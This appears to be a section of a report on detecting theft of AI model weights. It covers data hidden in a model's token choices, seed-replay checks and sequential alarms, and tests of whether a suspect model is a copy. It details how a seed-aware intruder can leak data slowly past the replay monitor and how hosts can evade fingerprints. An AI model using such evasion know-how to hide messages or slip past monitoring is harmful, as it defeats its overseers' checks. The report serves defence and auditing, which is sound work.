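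A longer theft gives the company more chances to notice. As an illustration, if its monitoring had a 5% chance of detecting the intruder on any given day, it would have a 92% chance of detecting a 50-day theft before it finished. The extra time only helps if the company is monitoring.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The software then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. An intruder who controls the server can replace this random choice with one that encodes data. An accomplice with an ordinary account receives the reply and decodes the data from the tokens. This technique of hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography.

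A thief who could choose each token freely from the vocabulary could hide about 17 bits in it, but the replies would be gibberish. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes a simple check that uses a language model to measure how improbable the outgoing text is. This forces the thief to write plausible sentences, but most sentences have several plausible continuations, so the thief can still hide data in the choice among them.

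Checks of average improbability are also easy to evade. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested one on models altered to run more cheaply. When they adjusted the randomness of an altered model's replies until their average improbability matched the original model's, the check did little better than guessing.

### Replaying requests with the same random seed

A stricter check compares each reply with the one the server should have produced. The server chooses tokens using seemingly random numbers, which it computes from a starting number called a seed. Given the same text and seed, a server running the model correctly should nearly always choose the same token. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check whether companies were running models correctly. A companion study by some of the same researchers, also from November 2025, used it to detect stolen weights.

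The check has five steps:

1. A gateway records each request and reply, with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the model once over the request and reply together, which gives the scores for every possible token at every position.
4. It uses the seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
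5. It measures how far the token actually sent falls short of that choice.

The third step is faster than writing the reply again because the server can process all the positions at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. This step also keeps the comparison fair after a mismatch. If the trusted server wrote its own reply, one different word early on would change everything after it.

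Many services choose tokens by a method called Gumbel-max sampling, which works as follows:

chosen token = the token *i* with the largest value of *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*.

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's raw score for token *i*, and *gᵢ* is a random number that the software generates from the seed. The temperature setting, *T*, controls how varied the replies are. The trusted server has the seed, so it can generate the same random numbers.

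Suppose *T* is 1 and the model is completing "The cat sat on the". It gives "mat" a raw score of 5.0, "sofa" 4.2 and "roof" 1.0. The seed produces random numbers of −0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The totals are 4.9, 5.1 and 1.2, so an honest server should choose "sofa".

The basic measure of suspicion is the gap between the total for the expected token and the total for the token sent:

Δ = (*ℓ* + *T* × *g* for the expected token) − (*ℓ* + *T* × *g* for the token sent).

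The gap is 0 for "sofa", 0.2 for "mat" and 3.9 for "roof". A small gap may well have an innocent cause. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that the order often depends on how many other requests a server is handling at the time. Rounding could easily push "mat" ahead of "sofa", but is very unlikely to push "roof" ahead.

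The companion study turns the gap into a score for how likely an honest server was to send the token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, write that score as

score = ln Φ(−Δ ÷ (*σ*√2)).

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the chance that rounding would close the gap, and *σ* is the assumed size of the rounding errors. When *σ* is 1, "sofa" scores −0.69, the highest possible value, "mat" scores −0.81, and "roof" scores −5.8.

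In the version that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, a token is safe if it scores at least −5. A token with a lower score is suspicious if it is near the top of the model's ranking by raw score, and dangerous if it is further down. "Roof" would be suspicious, because it has the third-highest raw score.

These labels make it possible to calculate how much data a thief could hide. If the check accepts only one token at a position, that position can't carry any data. If it accepts two, the thief can send one bit by choosing between them, and a choice of eight gives three bits. Adding up the bits over all positions gives an upper limit on how much data any method could hide in the choice of tokens.

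### What the replay check has to trust

The check assumes that an intruder controls the machine that runs the model, so other parts of the system have to be beyond the intruder's reach. It depends on these conditions:

- The trusted server runs the correct code and doesn't give the intruder another way to send data out.
- The log contains every reply exactly as it left the data centre, and nobody can change it afterwards.
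- The intruder can't predict or influence which replies the server will check.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds. Someone who could might try one seed after another until the honest reply happened to carry the right data, and every token would then match.
- Every outgoing message answers a recorded request, and the intruder can't send data in some other way, such as by varying the delay between tokens.

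The serving machine therefore can't write the log itself. The trusted server is easier to protect than the machine it checks because it can be slow, needs to send out little more than its verdicts, and can stay disconnected from other systems most of the time.

The check also needs only a small sample. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 459 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The companion study estimates that one chip doing these checks could cover about 200,000 chips serving customers. But sampling an altered reply helps only if the check can distinguish it from an unaltered one.

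### Results on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters

The companion study tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters (weights), from the Llama and Qwen families. It used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched when the trusted server replayed a request. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what a free choice of tokens could carry, which would make a theft take more than 200 times as long. The 0.5% in the table of theft times comes from this result.

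The false-positive rate was below 0.01%, or one honest token in 10,000. The figure has also appeared as 0.01 without the percent sign, which would mean one in 100, but the study's charts plot the rate as a percentage. A later test also supports the lower figure. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied a version of the rule to 250 honest replies from Llama-3.2-3B, containing 52,367 tokens. Their results imply that about four replies contained a token labelled dangerous, or about one token in 13,000 if each had just one. At a rate of one in 100, the rule would have labelled more than 500 tokens dangerous.

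The 0.5% is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the accomplice knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. Real thieves would probably manage less. But the figure may also be too optimistic, because the researchers ran the models on machines they controlled, where rounding caused few mismatches. When they sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the replies branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine. A busy commercial service may therefore produce more innocent mismatches for a thief to hide among.

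Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so the check would have to accept more tokens too. The main experiments didn't include speculative decoding.

A company could remove the mismatches by making its servers' outputs perfectly repeatable. Any difference on replay would then be evidence of a fault or an attack. One way is to process requests without grouping them, but Gond and colleagues note that this severely reduces how many a server can handle. Another requires rewriting low-level software and also slows the system down.

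The replay method can also be used for everyday checks on whether a company is running a compressed copy of a model, a form of substitution that a later section covers. Karvonen and colleagues tested their score, Token-DiFR, for this purpose by generating about a million tokens for each of nine configurations of three models. Token-DiFR distinguished a version with 4-bit weights from the original 16-bit version within 300 tokens, reaching more than 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

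Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences in hardware made it difficult to tell honest variation from a slight increase in temperature, or from a simulated fault that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top two. Both became detectable when the trusted server used the same hardware and software as the serving machine, or when the researchers gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

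Karvonen and colleagues also devised a check that compares a sample of the model's internal values instead of its tokens. It detected the 4-bit version from only two tokens. But it can't verify how the server chose those tokens, so it doesn't protect against messages hidden in them.

### An alarm that staff can check after every reply

With a false-positive rate of one token in 10,000, about 5% of legitimate 500-token replies would contain at least one false alarm. If the company replayed 10,000 such replies a day, it would get about 500 false alarms. Staff would soon ignore them, or loosen the threshold until the check no longer detected anything.

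Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured this problem using a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over 250 honest replies, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of trials on all four models. It also missed one of the two simulated attacks entirely. That attack used only tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which the check labelled suspicious rather than dangerous, and the rule ignored suspicious tokens. An auditor should therefore find out whether a company's alarm counts suspicious tokens as well as dangerous ones.

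The researchers' own method, published in October 2026, combines weak evidence from many replies. It classifies mismatches by the gap between the scores of the top two tokens, because rounding changes the result mostly when they are nearly tied. For each of seven thresholds, it records whether a reply contained a mismatch where the gap was at least that large. It then compares how often this happens with the rate during an earlier period when the server was known to be honest.

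The calculation resembles a series of bets. The monitor begins with one unit of evidence for each threshold, and after every reply multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the reply contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. *q* is the highest rate of such replies that is plausible given the honest period. *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before each reply using only earlier replies.

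Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If the true mismatch rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 1, so the evidence against an honest server does not grow on average. If the rate rises well above 10%, the evidence tends to grow quickly.

The monitor averages the evidence across the seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Someone who starts with one unit and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200 units. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that the honest period gave a misleading value of *q*. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if staff check the result after every reply for years.

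The researchers tested this method against two kinds of intruder. One didn't know the seed, so it couldn't tell which token the trusted server would expect. The other knew the seed and changed tokens only where the top two candidates were almost tied. For each attack, they built 1,000 sequences of 250 replies by repeatedly drawing from the same 250 replies.

| Model | Median replies before alarm, intruder without seed | Alarms within 250 replies, intruder with seed, slowest leak | Same intruder, medium leak | Same intruder, fastest leak |
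|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method detected the intruder without the seed every time and never raised a false alarm. It did much worse against the intruder with the seed, especially on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These two models produced more innocent mismatches, including some where the leading token was well ahead. Both activate only part of the model for each token, but four models are too few to show whether this design is responsible.

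The fastest leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.0304 bits per token, or about 0.18% of what a free choice of token could carry. At that rate, the 1 TB of weights in the earlier example would take about 560 days to leak, or 140 days with fourfold compression. A theft on that scale would involve far more than 250 replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would eventually detect it.

That depends partly on how much honest traffic the company uses for comparison. The researchers used 125 replies to set *q* for each threshold. If six of them, about 5%, contained the relevant kind of mismatch, the method would have to allow for a true rate as high as 14%. An intruder who raised the rate from 5% to 12% could then continue indefinitely with little risk of an alarm. With 10,000 honest replies and the same 5% rate, *q* would fall below 6%, and the monitor could eventually detect that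 intruder. This seems an easy improvement for any company with plenty of traffic.

The 1% limit on false alarms also assumes that later traffic resembles the honest period. New software, different hardware or a change in what customers ask could raise the rate of innocent mismatches, so the company would have to measure it again. If an intruder was already hiding data during the "honest" period, the monitor would treat the leak as normal.

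In the experiments, the accomplice also needed the service to return the probabilities of several likely tokens with each reply. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that Anthropic's main interface has no field for these. OpenAI doesn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding the probabilities would stop the attacks used in the experiments, but a thief could switch to a slower code that needs only the reply's text.

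### Compressing replies to allow tighter limits

A company can lower its cap on outgoing traffic without sending customers less text if it compresses replies before they leave the protected network and restores them outside. Rinberg and colleagues tested how much replies could be compressed by placing copies of a small model on both sides of the boundary. Both copies can predict most of the text, so the sender only has to transmit what they fail to predict.

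On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its size as tokens. Adding adapters trained on particular topics reduced it to 9%, or 10% when software chose the adapter from the customer's question. The common gzip program reduced it only to 77%. With compression to 10%, 1,000 GB of daily replies would fit under a daily cap of 100 GB. An intruder who could use the whole cap would then need 10 days, instead of one, to send 1 TB.

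This benefit doesn't multiply with the replay check's. Compression preserves every token, including any that carry hidden data, so a thief limited to 5 GB a day by the replay check could still send about 5 GB a day. The lower cap is mainly useful if the replay check fails. Compression may also be fragile, because both copies of the small model have to make identical predictions. The rounding differences that cause mismatches on replay can also make a compressed reply unreadable.

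A model's output can be shrunk further if the customer doesn't need its exact words. Asking a model to rewrite its answers to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressing them, reduced them to 3–4% of their original size.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a version of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected network attempts a problem, sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions, and revises its answer using the one-bit replies. If the service handled a billion requests a day and sent ten bits for each, an intruder who controlled every bit would still need 800 days to get 1 TB out.

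On easier tests, the ten answers helped the small model solve 23% to 72% of the problems that only larger models had solved. On harder tests, the range was 7% to 38%. These figures overstate the large model's contribution, because the small model often did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19% this way and 23% with the large model's answers. The large model also had access to the correct solutions when it answered, which it wouldn't have for a real customer. The game is therefore a long way from replacing ordinary replies, though it might suit a model that a company considers too dangerous to connect to the internet in any other way.

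### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor should get traffic totals from the network equipment, because an intruder who controls a server can also change the totals that server reports. The auditor compares the number of bytes sent with the size of the logged replies, after allowing for addresses and other overhead. A persistent surplus means data is leaving without being logged.

A tester who measures the cap on outgoing traffic with harmless random data should also check that someone noticed when the device cut off the transfer. The auditor should recalculate how long it would take to steal the smallest secret model on the servers, as well as the largest. If the cap rises automatically as business grows, the auditor should check who reviews the increases, because a tenfold rise since the company's last calculation means a model could be stolen in a tenth of the time.

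The auditor should choose the sample for the replay check after the company has sealed the log. The auditor can also open an ordinary customer account, save the replies it receives and compare them with the log. This would expose a server that sends one reply and records another. The replayed records contain customers' conversations, so the trusted server must protect them as carefully as the main service does.

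Testers can measure the detection rate by altering some replies to decoy accounts in a controlled way and counting how many of the altered replies the check finds. They should include slow leaks by an intruder who knows the seed, because an easy test would make the system look much better than it is. A result from someone else's model isn't a good substitute, since Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave opposite results in the October experiments.

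The alarm records should show what set off each alarm, who investigated, what they concluded and how long it took. If a company replays a million tokens a day and its check flags one honest token in 10,000, there should be about 100 flags a day, so an auditor who finds none for a month should suspect that the check has stopped working. The auditor should also examine every occasion when staff reset the honest period, and ask what evidence they had that the server was honest at the time.

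### What traffic checks miss

Caps and replay checks cover only the connections where a company has installed them. A backup system may send complete copies of the weights to another site every night with the company's permission, and an intruder at that site could take them without passing the main boundary. Encrypting the backups helps only if the key stays secret. At the fastest leak rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could send a 256-bit key in about 30 replies. An auditor should therefore check that the servers answering customers can't read the keys to the backups.

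Insiders can also take weights without causing unusual network traffic. An engineer might copy them to a disk or use an approved transfer to a research partner. The outgoing total would look normal for the transfer, so the auditor has to check who approved it and where the files went. These checks also can't detect someone training an imitation on a model's ordinary replies, because the traffic contains only genuine replies.

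Adapters are the hardest case for a host because they are so small. Under limits that make stealing a 1 TB model take 200 days, a thief could steal a 100 MB adapter in 29 minutes. At the slower rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it would take about 80 minutes. Both figures assume that the thief can use all of the host's reply traffic.

A separate cap on each customer's outgoing traffic would slow the theft of that customer's adapter. If one customer's model could send out only 100 MB a day, enough for about 17 million words, and the replay check limited hidden data to 0.5% of that, an intruder would need 200 days to send out a 100 MB adapter. If the replay check failed, it could take one day. The host would have to enforce the cap outside the machine that runs the model, and stop an intruder from moving the adapter to a machine with a higher cap.

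Monitoring installed today can't detect a theft that happened last year, but old records may help. If the network equipment's monthly totals show that only 40 GB left a cluster in a given month, nobody sent 250 GB of compressed weights from it over the network that month. An auditor can also replay old replies if the company kept the seeds, the exact version of the model and the software that ran it. However, many companies delete customers' conversations after a set period, and the replies in them can't be replayed after that.

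## Testing whether a suspect model is a copy

A stolen model may turn up months later as a file on a public website or behind another company's chat service, where its owner can test it directly. Comparing hashes rarely helps, because changing a single weight changes the hash, and whoever took the model has probably trained it further, merged it with another model or compressed it. Useful tests measure features that survive such changes.

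Some of these features are natural fingerprints, which a model acquires as a side effect of training. Others are marks that the owner plants on purpose, such as watermarks. An owner can look for a natural fingerprint even if nobody planned for a theft, but a planted mark only helps if the owner added it before the model leaked.

| Test | Kind of evidence | What the owner needs | Access needed to the suspect |
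|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Natural | The original weights | Its weights |
| Secret prompts | Planted | A list of prompts and answers | Answers to questions |
| Comparing answers | Natural | The original and some unrelated models | Answers to questions |
| Training order | Natural | A record of the order of the training data | Answers to questions, or a large sample of its text |

### Comparing weights

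Training starts from random weights, and traces of them remain in the finished model. Two models trained separately therefore have quite different weights, even if they learned from the same data, while a fine-tuned copy stays close to its original. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used this difference to calculate how likely a resemblance is to be a coincidence (*Independence Tests for Language Models*, 2025).

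Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and each unit has its own set of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary. Moving unit 17 to position 400, along with its connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one has no reason to resemble unit 17 in the other more than any other unit. In a fine-tuned copy, the two usually still match. The test has four steps:

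1. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairs follow the original order.
4. Convert the result to a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong between unrelated models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

The third step uses a rank correlation,

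*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*h*(*h*² − 1)],

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the distance between each unit's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has five units, and the best pairing matches units 1, 2 and 3 with their counterparts but swaps 4 and 5. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and *r* is 0.9. Five of the 120 possible pairings score at least 0.9, so the p-value is about 4%. With thousands of units, a coincidence this close is practically impossible.

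Zhu and colleagues compared every pair among 21 public models with the same architecture, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model that RAND counted, descends from Llama 2-70B. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different starting weights, the test found no sign that they were related.

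A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the copied model's units, which doesn't affect its answers. The researchers therefore devised a second test. Many models have two sets of weights in each layer that a thief apparently has to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. The second test pairs up the two models' units once with each set and checks whether the pairings agree. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its scores for 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread out much as true p-values would be, and its scores for related pairs were close to zero. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had cut down when it made Llama 3.2-3B from Llama 3.1-8B.

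*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based similarity scores fell clearly for some of six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, while a new measure, TrFP, stayed close to 1 for all six. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a reduced similarity can still be far above chance.

A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether any copying was allowed. This is a problem for a customer that fine-tuned a public model, because every other fine-tuned version of that model would also match. The customer could subtract the public model's weights from both its own model's and the suspect's, then compare the differences. It would need to run the same comparison on models known not to be copies, since two companies that train on similar data may change the weights in similar ways.

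### Secret prompts planted in the model

An owner usually can't see the weights behind a rival's chat service, but it can ask the service questions. The owner fine-tunes its own model in advance to give unusual answers to a list of secret prompts. It later sends those prompts to the suspect and counts the matching answers. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tested an early version of this idea on 11 models and 51 fine-tuned descendants.

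Good prompts and answers are hard to choose. A model can easily memorise prompts made of random characters, but a host can easily filter them out. Ordinary sentences are harder to spot, but pairing them with random answers harms the model, and fine-tuning soon erases the pairings. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) proposed answers that are sensible but uncommon. The model ranks every possible next token by probability. The owner sets aside the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks the secret answer at random from the next three. After "For the picnic, we packed a", the most likely words might include "blanket" and "basket", and the secret answer might be "kite".

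Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 such marks in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its performance. In a separate test with 1,024 marks, 77% survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, compared with 9% of marks made from ordinary sentences with random answers. When they planted 8,192 marks, more than 60% survived. They also cite earlier work that attacked planted marks by merging models.

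Having many marks is useful because each test may reveal its prompts to the suspect's host, which can then block them. Nasery and colleagues recommend assuming that a mark is useless after one test. At 20 prompts a test, 24,576 marks would be enough for about 1,200 tests, though a fine-tuned copy would no longer respond to every mark.

An owner that gives its model to several hosts can also put a different set of marks in each copy, to trace a leaked copy to its host. Colluding hosts could compare their copies' answers and block any prompt on which they differed. To prevent this, Nasery and colleagues give each mark to a random selection of copies, so that colluding hosts share some marks, which they can't spot by comparison. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluding hosts, the researchers could nearly always identify at least one culprit if each copy carried about 500 marks.

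A fingerprint can survive ordinary fine-tuning more easily than a host's deliberate attempts to hide a copy. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes a lack of systematic studies of malicious hosts. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) examined one aspect of the problem, using prompts that bring out a model's existing preference for one word over another. An attacker who knew the prompts and word pairs could train the model to evade detection completely, but the test still caught nearly all copies when the attacker knew only the general method.

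The owner also has to prove that it didn't invent the list afterwards. A dishonest owner could question someone else's model, note its odd answers and present them as secret marks. To rule this out, the owner can give an auditor a hash of the list before the model leaves the owner's machines.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose an owner has 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each answer. If the matches are independent, the probability of five or more is

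Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*), for *k* from 5 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* prompts match. The total is about 1.4 in a million.

This is strong evidence against a single model that the owner already suspected for other reasons. But an owner who screened a million unrelated models should expect about one false accusation. If the million also included one real copy, a model with five matches would be slightly more likely to be unrelated than to be the copy, even if the test was certain to catch the copy.

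The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of models tested. To keep the risk of any false accusation below 1% across a million models, the owner has to keep it below one in 100 million for each model, which requires seven matches. The stricter threshold misses more real copies, as the last column shows for a copy in which heavy fine-tuning has left only 30% of the marks.

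| Matches required out of 20 | Chance that an unrelated model passes | Expected false accusations in a million | Chance of catching the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 in a million | 43 | 89% |
| 5 | 1.4 in a million | 1.4 | 76% |
| 6 | 3.4 in 100 million | 0.03 | 58% |
| 7 | 7 in 10 billion | 0.0007 | 39% |

Using more prompts solves this problem. With 100 prompts, 11 matches would satisfy the 1% limit, and the owner would catch the same copy more than 99.9% of the time.

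These results depend heavily on the 1% figure. In Nasery and colleagues' experiments, the unmarked model gave the secret answer with an average probability of 1.4%. At that rate, five or more matches out of 20 would occur about seven times in a million, which is about five times as often as at 1%. Models trained on similar text may also share odd answers, so the matches may not be independent. The owner should therefore measure the match rate on many unrelated models.

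Nasery and colleagues also give a limit that holds for any unrelated model:

false-positive rate ≤ exp[−(2 ÷ *M*) × (*m* − *M* ÷ *k*)²].

*M* is the number of marks, *k* is the number of candidate answers for each mark (three in the main experiments), and *m* is the number of matches required, which must exceed *M* ÷ *k*. An unrelated model's answers don't depend on which candidate the owner picked, so on average it can match at most a third of the marks. With 20 marks, that is 6.7 matches, so the formula gives no protection at a threshold of five. With 1,024 marks and a threshold of 77%, the limit falls to about 10⁻¹⁶⁹.

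A published p-value can also be too low. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests a fingerprint on general questions outside its subject. For one 7-billion-parameter model, most of the p-values were below 0.05, and one was 0.00008. Even the version with no fingerprint had a p-value of 0.014. An owner that treated such p-values as exact would underestimate the risk of a false accusation.

### Comparing answers statistically

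If the owner planted no marks, it can check whether the suspect's answers resemble the original's more than an unrelated model's would. But raw similarity is a poor guide. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two unrelated models did.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) adds a comparison with several unrelated control models. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect, the original and the controls, and records the first token of each answer. The tester then calculates how often the suspect's token matches the original's and how often it matches each control's.

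Suppose the suspect agrees with the original on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten controls on 330. A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.00002, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the suspect agreed with the original on only 350, the p-value would be about 0.17, and the tester couldn't conclude anything.

The ten comparisons also need a correction, for which Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni method. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With an overall limit of 5%, the smallest must be no more than 0.05 ÷ 10, the next no more than 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05. The tester declares the suspect a derivative only if every comparison passes. This corrects for the ten controls used with one suspect, but screening many suspects requires a further correction. If each suspect's test has up to a 5% chance of a false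 positive, a search through 1,000 unrelated models could falsely flag as many as 50.

On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the method's matches were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true matches. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. A much larger share of the matches would be wrong in a collection where copies are rare.

The choice of controls can also produce errors. If the original is a coding model and the controls are general chatbots, any other coding model may look like a copy. If one of the controls secretly descends from the original, the test will miss real copies. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), which builds its probes from the original model's scores for possible next tokens, makes a similar assumption. A thief who expected such a test could change the model's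 answers to suspicious-looking prompts.

### Traces of the training order

A language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not predict the later examples any better than the earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether a suspect model is a copy, without anything having been planted beforehand.

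The owner takes a random sample of its model's training examples and scores each one by the probability the suspect model assigns to it. The owner then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the examples' positions in the training order. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the owner can reduce noise by subtracting an unrelated model's scores before calculating the correlation.

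The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 gives an inconclusive p-value of about 0.16 over 10,000 examples, but a p-value below 10⁻²³ over a million. If the developer shuffled the data properly, these p-values are exact regardless of what data the suspect model was trained on.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Some of the models were averages of several fine-tuned versions, so the trace can survive at least this kind of merging. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test also showed that one model had almost certainly learned from a version of a dataset that included duplicates, although its documentation says it was trained on the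 version without them.

The method also works, though less efficiently, when the owner has only text the suspect produced. The owner can search that text for phrases from the training data, but this takes several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most social media accounts produce. A second approach needs only a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to retrain its model several times on reshuffled data from the end of training. In experiments with very small models, the second approach could no longer detect a copy that had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

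These tests depend on a record of the training order, which a developer might not think to keep. An auditor can ask the developer to save this record and deposit a hash of it. If the developer doesn't want to reveal all its data to an outside expert, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Distinguishing stolen weights from distillation

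In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers, without needing that model's weights. The new model can start from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. A weight comparison that finds no match is therefore evidence against stolen weights but not against distillation.

Distillation can still make the two models' answers similar, but so can training on the same websites, many of which contain text written by popular chatbots. Auditors can't tell which was the cause from similar answers alone.

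Planted marks can help distinguish a copy of a model's weights from a model distilled from its conversations. The owner could prepare 200 secret prompts and let its public service answer only 100 of them, in conversations with the accounts it suspects. A copy of the weights could answer prompts from both groups correctly. A distilled model could have learned only the first 100 answers directly. The other 100 also show how often matches occur by chance.

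Owners can also put a statistical watermark in a model's answers. At each step, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two and slightly favours one half. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up a faint version of the preference. If 52% of its tokens came from the favoured half instead of the expected 50%, a sample of 10,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 0.00003. Someone who stole the weights could leave out the watermarking software, so finding no watermark doesn't rule out theft.

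### The accusations of September 2026

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud companies, resellers and a grey market of proxies that hid where the requests came from. These routes give access to a model's answers but not to its weights.

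China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The article, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, also says the advisory gave no evidence. It adds that in July the ministry said many American companies had trained on Chinese models' outputs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers had already pointed to a lack of evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September.

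The advisory's sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models and the skills allegedly taken from them, but describe no test of the Chinese models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train the original R1, but might have used it for later versions of either model.

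The American companies' account records could be good evidence that someone collected answers in bulk. Linking the accounts to a particular Chinese company would take more evidence, such as payment details or network addresses. Showing that the company then trained a model on the answers would take still more evidence. The public can't check any of these steps without the records.

Independent researchers could check some related claims. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1 and V3, but the weights of Claude and most of OpenAI's models are secret, so only Anthropic and OpenAI can compare them directly. They could run the test privately or let a neutral expert do it. A match would mean that someone had stolen the weights, but finding no match would leave the distillation claim unresolved.

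The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. A company could plant marks at the same time, deposit a hash of them, and let a neutral expert test the next Chinese model for them. This would give the public much better evidence than a count of requests. But some suspected accounts will belong to innocent customers, who would also receive altered answers.

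*AttnDiff* (2026) warns that mistaken accusations of copying could lead to legal disputes with legitimate developers, and calls for human review alongside the statistics.

### Whether a host trained on a customer's data

A customer may worry more about a host using its documents or conversations to improve the host's own models than about a stolen adapter. The customer can prepare to test for this by planting records in the data it uploads. A law firm, for example, could invent 100 clients and write two versions of each client's record, with different file numbers. For each client, it would toss a coin to choose which version to upload and keep the other secret.

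Later, the firm checks which version of each record the host's general model assigns a higher probability. It shouldn't test the model that the host fine-tuned for it, because that model was meant to be trained on the records. If the general model never learned from the data, the uploaded version should get the higher probability about half the time. A score of 70 or more out of 100 would occur by chance about once in 25,000 tests. The coin tosses make this figure reliable, as long as the unused versions stay secret. If the service returns only text, the firm has to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

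A low score is weak evidence that the host behaved properly. The host may have filtered out strange records, or the model may have been trained on each one too few times to memorize it. A high score doesn't identify the culprit either, because the records could have reached the model through a contractor or a public leak.

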